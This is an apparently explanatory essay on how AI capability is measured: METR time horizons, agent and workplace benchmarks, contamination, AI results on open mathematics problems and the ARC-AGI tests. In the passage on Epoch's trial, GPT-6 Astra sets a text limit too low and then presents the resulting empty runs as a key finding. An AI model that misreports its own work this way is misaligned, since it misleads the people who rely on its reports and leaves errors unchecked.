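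GPT-5, from August 2025, is a convenient example. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. Those two points give a k of about 0.81, from which we can work out the rest of the curve:

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
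| 5 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time therefore has to give it tasks less than a fifth as long as its headline horizon. If the curve still held for much shorter tasks, 99% reliability would require tasks about half a minute long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could invalidate the result.

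A model can reliably complete some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could delegate those with some confidence, but the horizon doesn't help to identify them.

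METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of the company or project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours. An employee who knew the project well might be much quicker. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when a program checked it.

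Horizons also vary by field, and the figure called "the time horizon of AI" is for software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### The horizon outgrows the test

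The original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the doubling time may have fallen to four months from 2024. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

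Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly every task in the test, leaving few long ones to distinguish it from a better model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, but it still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

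*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a problem with short tasks too. It reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do a 3-minute task is close to doing a 30-minute one, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes far more improvement, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may therefore reflect the choice of tasks. By the same reasoning, recent doublings represent more progress than the early ones did.

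In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of these tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

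This pattern fits the way developers train AI models, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. It may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good idea. Earlier in November, METR (2026) had evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

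### Tests that look more like a job

Developers now report results on agent benchmarks, which require a model to operate software over many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, includes these three scores among others. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
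| Agents' Last Exam (work in many fields) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |

Astra's 73% on OSWorld includes credit for partly finished tasks and covers only tasks that work without internet access, so it does not mean that Astra completes 73% of computer jobs. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. On AutomationBench, Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score but still scored well below 50%. OpenAI placed Claude Fable 5.1 second on that benchmark, at 31.4%.

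The leading models scored almost the same on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, a coding test. OpenAI reported 53.5% for Claude Fable 5, 53.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.3% for Astra. OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to follow each project's conventions and avoid needless complexity, similar to those in its coding product, so Astra's score partly reflects those instructions.

Epoch AI tested more directly whether models could do its own employees' work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to each other, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

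Epoch still considers 65% a failed task, and would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have earned most of their marks on the easier requirements. In one experiment on other AI models, Astra set their text limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who relied on the report without checking the set-up would have drawn the wrong conclusion, so a person still had to review the work carefully.

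However, models can become good enough at a task quite suddenly. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Improving from 90% to 100% on a task may be worth more to an employer than improving from zero to 90%. The next generation still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met it.

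Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work, and even the larger tests cover only a fraction of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark questions. Coverage was 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor makes benchmarks, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out such gaps.

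In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think broad coverage is the wrong goal. They expect the benefits of AI to be very uneven, and many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best models. They concentrated their 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November, though they rated it poor at software engineering. The benchmark is a sensible way to choose a model for expensive work, but a high score would be little evidence that AI can do most jobs, as OpenAI's charter definition of AGI requires.

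### What happens inside companies

A benchmark score measures only how well a task was done, while a company also has to decide what to build, check the result and get it to customers. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer then doubles, and the share that the firm later reverses does not rise.

That would be good evidence that the extra code was usable. It would be weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done, because developers told to double their pull requests can split the same work into smaller pieces. Code can also be mediocre but not bad enough to revert.

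More code also doesn't necessarily lead to many more releases, because writing it is only part of producing software. Suppose a firm spends four of every ten hours of work on a release writing code. If AI makes the writing three times as fast, those four hours become one hour and twenty minutes, and the other six don't change. The firm can then release about 36% more in the same time. Even with excellent models for writing code, it would have to speed up planning, reviewing and testing to gain much more.

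AI companies may be a special case, since their staff know the tools best and much of their work is code. METR examined one from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its main estimate, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

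OpenAI and Google have estimated shorter time horizons for the work their own staff give to AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares these estimates with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That would put OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes.

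Naam blames the gap on the messiness of real work, and METR's finding about messy tasks supports this. But the extrapolation uses a combined index of many benchmarks to extend METR's measurements, and a different index could give a different multiple. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible, in which case failures on them would shorten the horizon without showing any weakness in the model. A gap of more than thirtyfold would be hard to explain entirely by the choice of index and impossible tasks, and it is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of what an office can delegate.

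### How much of this work is new to the model?

A good score on any of these tests is evidence of useful performance but much weaker evidence of general intelligence, partly because the people who build the tests can only collect kinds of work that somebody already does. They also write the instructions, supply the files and decide how to grade the results, whereas in an ordinary job, working out what needs doing can be the hardest part.

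The scores also don't show how a model acquired its skill. OpenAI attributes Astra's professional abilities partly to "targeted training for professional environments". The rise on AutomationBench from 18.1% to 41.4% could come from getting better at handling unfamiliar software, from practice with similar software, or from both. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the Astra scores as evidence on several proposed components of general intelligence, and how the skill was acquired matters a great deal when the scores are used that way.

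AI's usefulness in real work rules out the crudest version of the sceptics' case, in which models are only giant lookup tables, because real work is full of novelty. Each client has different files, and a company's private code may contain combinations that appear nowhere in a model's training data. Epoch could hardly use AI to make charts in its daily work if the model only repeated stored answers. But a new invoice in a familiar format is much less challenging than a new kind of accounting, and a pull request that a developer specified and reviewed could involve either kind of novelty.

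On Epoch's tasks, the models did better when the task was clearly defined and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean one. A new employee would have to pick up that style in the first few weeks. These results are only weak evidence of where models struggle, because they cover just 11 tasks from one organisation.

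Computer security allows a more direct comparison because people keep finding new flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Recent flaws may be harder to exploit, so we can't attribute the whole drop to lost familiarity. During the newer test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it can't have memorised.

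## How can a test tell reasoning from recall?

A model that gives a correct answer may have worked it out, retrieved it, or adapted the solution to a similar problem. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but that answer appears all over the internet, so a model could give it without doing any arithmetic. If the puzzle is changed so that a notebook and a pen cost $2.30 together and the notebook costs two dollars more, a model that remembers only "five cents" will get the pen's price wrong. A model will correctly answer 15 cents whether it remembers to subtract the difference and halve what is left or sets up the equation from scratch.

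Adapting a known method is also a kind of reasoning, and much skilled work consists of it. So a test of general intelligence should detect copied answers and also measure how far problems can differ from familiar ones before a model starts to fail.

Reading a model's written working is of limited help in telling reasoning from recall. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three leading models had written to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. The final answer was right in 154 of them, but 24 of those contained a false step. In such cases, the model could have memorised the answer, guessed it, or made two mistakes that cancelled out. The count of 24 is uncertain because reviewers often disagreed about the steps, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the cases.

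Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight AI models to look for errors in the solutions. Giving the models the correct answer helped them catch many more of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but did not measurably help with those that ended in the right one. An examiner who relies on an answer key will also tend to miss flawed solutions with correct answers. Even when a model's written steps are sound, they don't prove that it reasoned its way to the answer, because they may not match the computation that produced it.

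### Contamination and distance

Contamination is the leaking of test questions, or close copies of them, into training data. It can happen by accident, because people post exam questions on forums, translate them and discuss them in papers, and pretraining data can include all of this. Problems also vary in their distance from the training data, meaning how much they differ from the most similar material the model has learned from. Developers can shorten that distance without copying any questions, for example by training on many puzzles like those in the ARC tests.

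Outsiders can't measure contamination exactly because the leading companies keep their training data secret. Even with full access, a search for matching text would miss paraphrased questions. The distance between a test question and the training data is even harder to measure, because researchers have no agreed unit for it. Counting shared words would be misleading. The notebook puzzle shares few words with the bat-and-ball puzzle but needs the same method, while changing the latter so that the bat costs twice as much as the ball would keep nearly all the words but change the method. Chollet's "generalization difficulty" is an attempt to define something similar to distance, but nobody can compute it.

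Testers can sometimes detect recall by using mistakes in the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. If a model confidently gave one of those answers, it had quite possibly seen the key. This method works only for questions with faulty reference answers, and most safeguards try to prevent recall instead of detecting it afterwards.

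### Private and recent questions

The simplest precaution is to ask questions that nobody has published. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes a project called First Proof, in which a group of mathematicians chose ten research questions that they had solved but not published. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and their solutions eight days later. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten questions. At least two of the questions had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

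Using unpublished theorems rules out a stored copy of the solution, but an unpublished theorem may still closely resemble a published one. Companies also ran their own unreleased models on the problems, so outsiders could not see how much help the models had. For its second round, the First Proof team requires companies to give it access and transparency.

Private tests can also raise suspicion when a developer is involved in creating them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics questions. Epoch AI, which runs the test, discloses that OpenAI funded the test's original four tiers. But Claude Fable 5.1, made by Anthropic, which did not fund the questions, scored 88% on the same tier, so OpenAI's involvement can hardly explain most of Astra's score.

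Testers can instead use material too recent for the model to have trained on. OpenAI did this with its newer version of ExploitBench, the hacking test on which Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%.

That drop is hard to interpret because of what the newer version contains. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a set of only 20 flaws, all serious ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. To succeed, a model has to make the browser run code of the attacker's choosing. OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not permit this under the test's conditions, so 100% may be out of reach. If only half did, the highest possible score would be 50%, and Astra's 39% would be 78% of that. A limit on the number of steps also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which was 5.5% but rose to 11.5% when the model hit fewer limits.

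Models sometimes score well on unfamiliar material. OpenAI also used SRE-Bench, a new test in which a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol.

### Familiar questions with something changed

When researchers can't keep test questions secret, they can alter them. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into templates so that a program could swap the names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions that needed the same steps, and were usually lower than on the original questions. The researchers also added relevant-sounding remarks that didn't affect the answer, and some scores fell by as much as 65%. In a problem about a boy picking kiwis, the added remark was that five of them were smaller than average,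 and some models subtracted those five from the total.

Changing the numbers in a problem detects a model that has memorised the answer but not one that has memorised the steps for solving it. In the notebook puzzle, for example, a model that has memorised the halving trick can apply it to any pair of prices. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which would lower a model's score even if it had memorised nothing. The irrelevant remarks mainly test whether a model gets distracted, which can happen even to a model that can reason.

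The models in that study are long out of date, and the best current ones handle small changes much better. The top five averaged 85.8% on the grouped variants in *Humanity's First Exam*, which is a sign of this. However, that exam tests consistency more than recall, because one careless mistake is enough to fail a group.

Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine, where each column carries over at nine instead of ten, the same digits add up to 100. GPT-4 was almost perfect at ordinary addition and much worse in base nine. It also did worse at chess when the knights and bishops swapped starting places, and at a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. The researchers also checked whether the model understood the new rule, because a low score might otherwise only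 mean it had misread the instructions.

Changing the rules of a problem tests adaptation better than changing its numbers, because the usual answer is then wrong. But people also make mistakes when rules change, so a lower score does not prove that a model was only recalling answers. Examples such as arithmetic in base nine stop being unfamiliar once developers know about them, and a current model could write a short program to do the sums.

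Inventing new rules without leaving gaps is also difficult. Yeadon and colleagues had to drop three questions set in imaginary universes because the invented physics was too vague to give a single answer. A model marked wrong on such a question may have reasoned well.

### Generated tasks

A computer can generate new mazes or logic puzzles for every test, so a model can't pass by recalling stored answers, but it may still pass by recalling a method. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, exclude Sudoku and the Towers of Hanoi because simple algorithms solve them. A model that has learned such an algorithm can solve new puzzles without working out a method itself.

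Their own test suite, ProofGrid, uses abstract logic. Models write, check and repair proofs in a notation small enough to explain in a short prompt, and a program checks every step. One very simple exercise of this type would be to derive "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q". The letters don't stand for anything, so knowledge of the world or of famous theorems is no help. For three older models, Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared results on a basic ProofGrid task with scores on MATH 500, a well-known set of mathematics questions:

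| Model | MATH 500 | ProofGrid, basic proof writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score about equally well on MATH 500, but Gemini scores almost twice as high on ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks. Familiarity with the MATH 500 questions may partly explain why the gap appears on only one test. ProofGrid is also stricter, since one bad step can ruin a proof, whereas MATH 500 gives full credit for a right answer even if the reasoning is faulty.

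The best models did well on several of ProofGrid's basic tasks, but the hardest tasks remained far from solved. Models often wrote faulty proof steps that they rejected when shown those steps alone. They apparently had the knowledge needed to spot the errors but did not use it while writing the proof.

### Problems nobody has solved

All of these methods leave some doubt about what a model had seen before. Open research problems are the strongest safeguard available, provided they really are open, because a model can't recall a solution that nobody has found.

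A problem listed as open may already have been solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" on the list between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those had been solved years earlier. A model that "solved" one of these could have been repeating an obscure paper. This is much less likely for famous problems, which specialists follow closely.

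In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. Erdős had guessed in 1946 that, for points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof came up while the company was evaluating the model. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes results of this kind as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. One such result is enough to show that AI can do this, but not how often.

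By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a function built from polynomials satisfies a simple condition on its derivatives, another polynomial function can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone could check the example very quickly but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. The result is therefore hard to explain as the product of trying enormous numbers of candidates.

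In September OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a machine-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. An open problem is a weaker safeguard against recall when somebody is already close to an answer, because unpublished ideas can reach a developer or its model.

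OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of problems fully solved at 63%, and the share solved only in special cases at another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

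One of the October proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on the centre line of a vertical strip one unit wide. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at each edge. The model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side, and a computer has checked the proof. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called it an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined" proving without the full hypothesis. Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis on 20 November.

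Another October paper settled whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not need such a definition.

Only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, were counterexamples. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at the 300 open problems that papers mention most often and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. Together, these figures are strong evidence against some people's suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. They suspected this because several of the early successes were refutations. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more from late July,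 against conjectures that were 30 and 153 years old. A counterexample can sometimes be a lucky find, whereas a general proof has to cover every case, but some counterexamples take as much insight as a proof.

### How much of the reasoning was new?

Human mathematicians had already supplied many of the ideas in these proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* examines two of the ten results that OpenAI released in August. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in very high-dimensional spaces. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and OpenAI's paper did not credit them. The other showed that at least one group, a kind of algebraic structure, can't be approximated by simpler groups in a particular way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published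 in 2016 and 2019.

Scientific American concludes that the model's strength is its "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces", and that it does not make profound leaps. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the second proof "creative and at the same time elementary", and both descriptions can be accurate. The complaint about missing credit is a serious one about academic conduct, but it doesn't mean that the model copied the solution. Nobody had put those pieces together before, and human proofs also build on earlier ones.

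The same pattern appears in October. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer found it in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". A lookup table could return Sauer's papers but could not apply their technique to two new problems. Even the zeta function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the papers could use them to do many new things.

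Extensive search alone does not convincingly explain most of the October results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. That is very little search for problems that specialists had failed to solve. The Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents, and OpenAI says the zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure either, so these two are weaker evidence of efficient reasoning.

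OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October proofs. For the others, nobody outside the company can check whether the prompt contained a useful hint. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's explanation that humans prepared the August manuscripts with the model after it had found the arguments.

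### Which problems count

A list of successes can mislead if nobody knows how many problems the model tried. OpenAI called its August results a "selection". The October figure of 4,000 was more informative. For another comparison, *Mathematicians will soon be out of a job* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google system that attempted open Erdős problems and conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns.

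| Set of problems | Tried | Solved or advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Google, number-pattern conjectures | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI, October release | about 4,000 | 372 | about 9% |

If we count only full solutions, OpenAI's rate falls to about 6%. These rates would be low for an exam, but they are impressive for problems that no human had solved. A model can't recall a proof that didn't exist, so the failures don't cast doubt on the successes, but they do limit what we can say about how general the reasoning is. The solved problems may have been the ones where all the necessary ideas were already in the literature, and the other 90% may have needed new ideas.

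The problems that AI solves may also be easier than they sound. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI asks how hard people had previously tried to solve them. A conjecture can stay open for 50 years because it is extremely difficult, or because only three people ever looked at it. Epoch therefore built a benchmark of open problems sorted by significance, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. OpenAI is the only organisation that has bought access to these programs. It can presumably use them to test many attempts, so a solution is more informative if we know how many attempts came before it.

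Fixing a list of problems in advance prevents anyone from selecting only the successes afterwards. *How much has discovery accelerated? (2026)* uses several such lists, including the Millennium Prize problems, as a crude measure of progress, and concludes that AI has probably sped up mathematics but that the effect is hard to measure. djbinder's ranking of the 100 most-discussed open problems suggests a much larger change. In the six months to early December, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. OpenAI's choice of what to publish can't explain this, because the ranking is based on how often papers mention each problem.

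Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that AI is using up good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Testing models on open problems, the best safeguard against recall, may therefore become harder just as models get better at passing other tests.

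### Almost all of it is mathematics

In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) said that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems posed by one man, Paul Erdős. The October release covered most broad areas of mathematics, so that limit no longer applies. But unlike much other work, a mathematical problem has an exact statement that usually contains everything needed to recognise a solution, and a failed attempt uses only computation. Success in mathematics therefore can't settle the separate dispute over whether AI reasons well only where answers can be checked.

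In computer security, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware, without planting flaws or laying out a route to success. Some challenges required finding a new flaw, while others could be solved with a known one in a realistic set-up. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded on 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. Astra can therefore successfully attack some real systems without a prepared route, but security is still a field in which testers can check an attack by running it.

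## What do the ARC-AGI tests show?

The ARC-AGI tests measure adaptation more directly than most benchmarks, because every task has its own rule and nobody tells the test-taker what it is. Chollet released the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. For years, models did badly on tasks that untrained people could solve. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

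### Grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts at getting every cell right. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles require only core knowledge, which children usually have by the age of four. Chollet had limited his proposed tasks to the same kind of knowledge. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help.

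In one of the simplest puzzles, every row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell and two black ones. The example pairs show that the position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row:

| Row in the first grid | Same row in the second grid |
|---|---|
| Grey, black, black | Red, red, red |
| Black, grey, black | Yellow, yellow, yellow |
| Black, black, grey | Green, green, green |

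If the grey cells in the new grid are, from top to bottom, on the right, on the left and in the middle, the rows in the answer are green, red and yellow. People take about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Models usually receive the grids as digits, so a row with grey on the left is written 5 0 0 and becomes 2 2 2.

Two people who tried the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. o3 was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize attributes the improvement to this test-time reasoning, since models without it still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026.

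A program could always get a low score on ARC-AGI-1 without much adaptation, though. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but the rules have more parts and people need about five minutes per puzzle. The best entry in that year's competition, which strictly limited computation, scored 24%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, so the leading models had become hard to distinguish by their scores on this test.

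ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-2 as 100% solvable by people. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, this means that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved at least part of it. The writer knows of nobody who has solved all 120 puzzles used to rank models.

### Had the models practised?

Private puzzles have new rules, but they resemble the public ones. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, the model would have practised on something similar to most of the private ones. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, although it can't tell whether developers intended it.

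Its main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of digits without mentioning the test or any colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and referred to 6 as magenta. Both match the colour code used in ARC puzzles, so Gemini had clearly learned from ARC material. But knowing that 3 means green doesn't help find a puzzle's rule, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much this familiarity raised the model's score.

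Another way to check whether a model understands a rule is to ask it to do more with it. Someone who understands the grey-cell rule should also be able to spot a wrongly coloured grid and correct it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each rule, a model had to:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it
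- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the standard way, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the models passed all five on 1% to 8%. MiniMax M2.5 solved more puzzles than Kimi K2.5 in the standard way (73% to 63%), but Kimi passed all five other tests on almost twice as many puzzles.

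Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for a rule and then gave a wrong answer on another test of the same rule. Only 21% of these wrong answers agreed with the model's own program, so the model was usually breaking a rule it had already stated correctly. Passing five tests is harder than passing one, but that doesn't explain these contradictions.

Beger and colleagues didn't give the five tests to a comparison group of people, so we don't know how far human scores would fall. Some of the supposed mistakes may be defensible. For instance, the grey-cell examples also fit a rule for wider grids that divides each row into three regions. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort and were months old when the results appeared in September 2026. The results are still good evidence that ARC-AGI-1 scores overstated how well those models understood the rules, but we can learn little from them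 about the models that later mastered ARC-AGI-3.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

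In a game called ls20, for example, the player carries a symbol through a maze and has to make it match a target by touching markers that rotate it or change its colour. Moving uses energy, and each refuelling station works only once. A new player has to discover all of this by experimenting. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and the later ones require the player to combine what they have learned so far.

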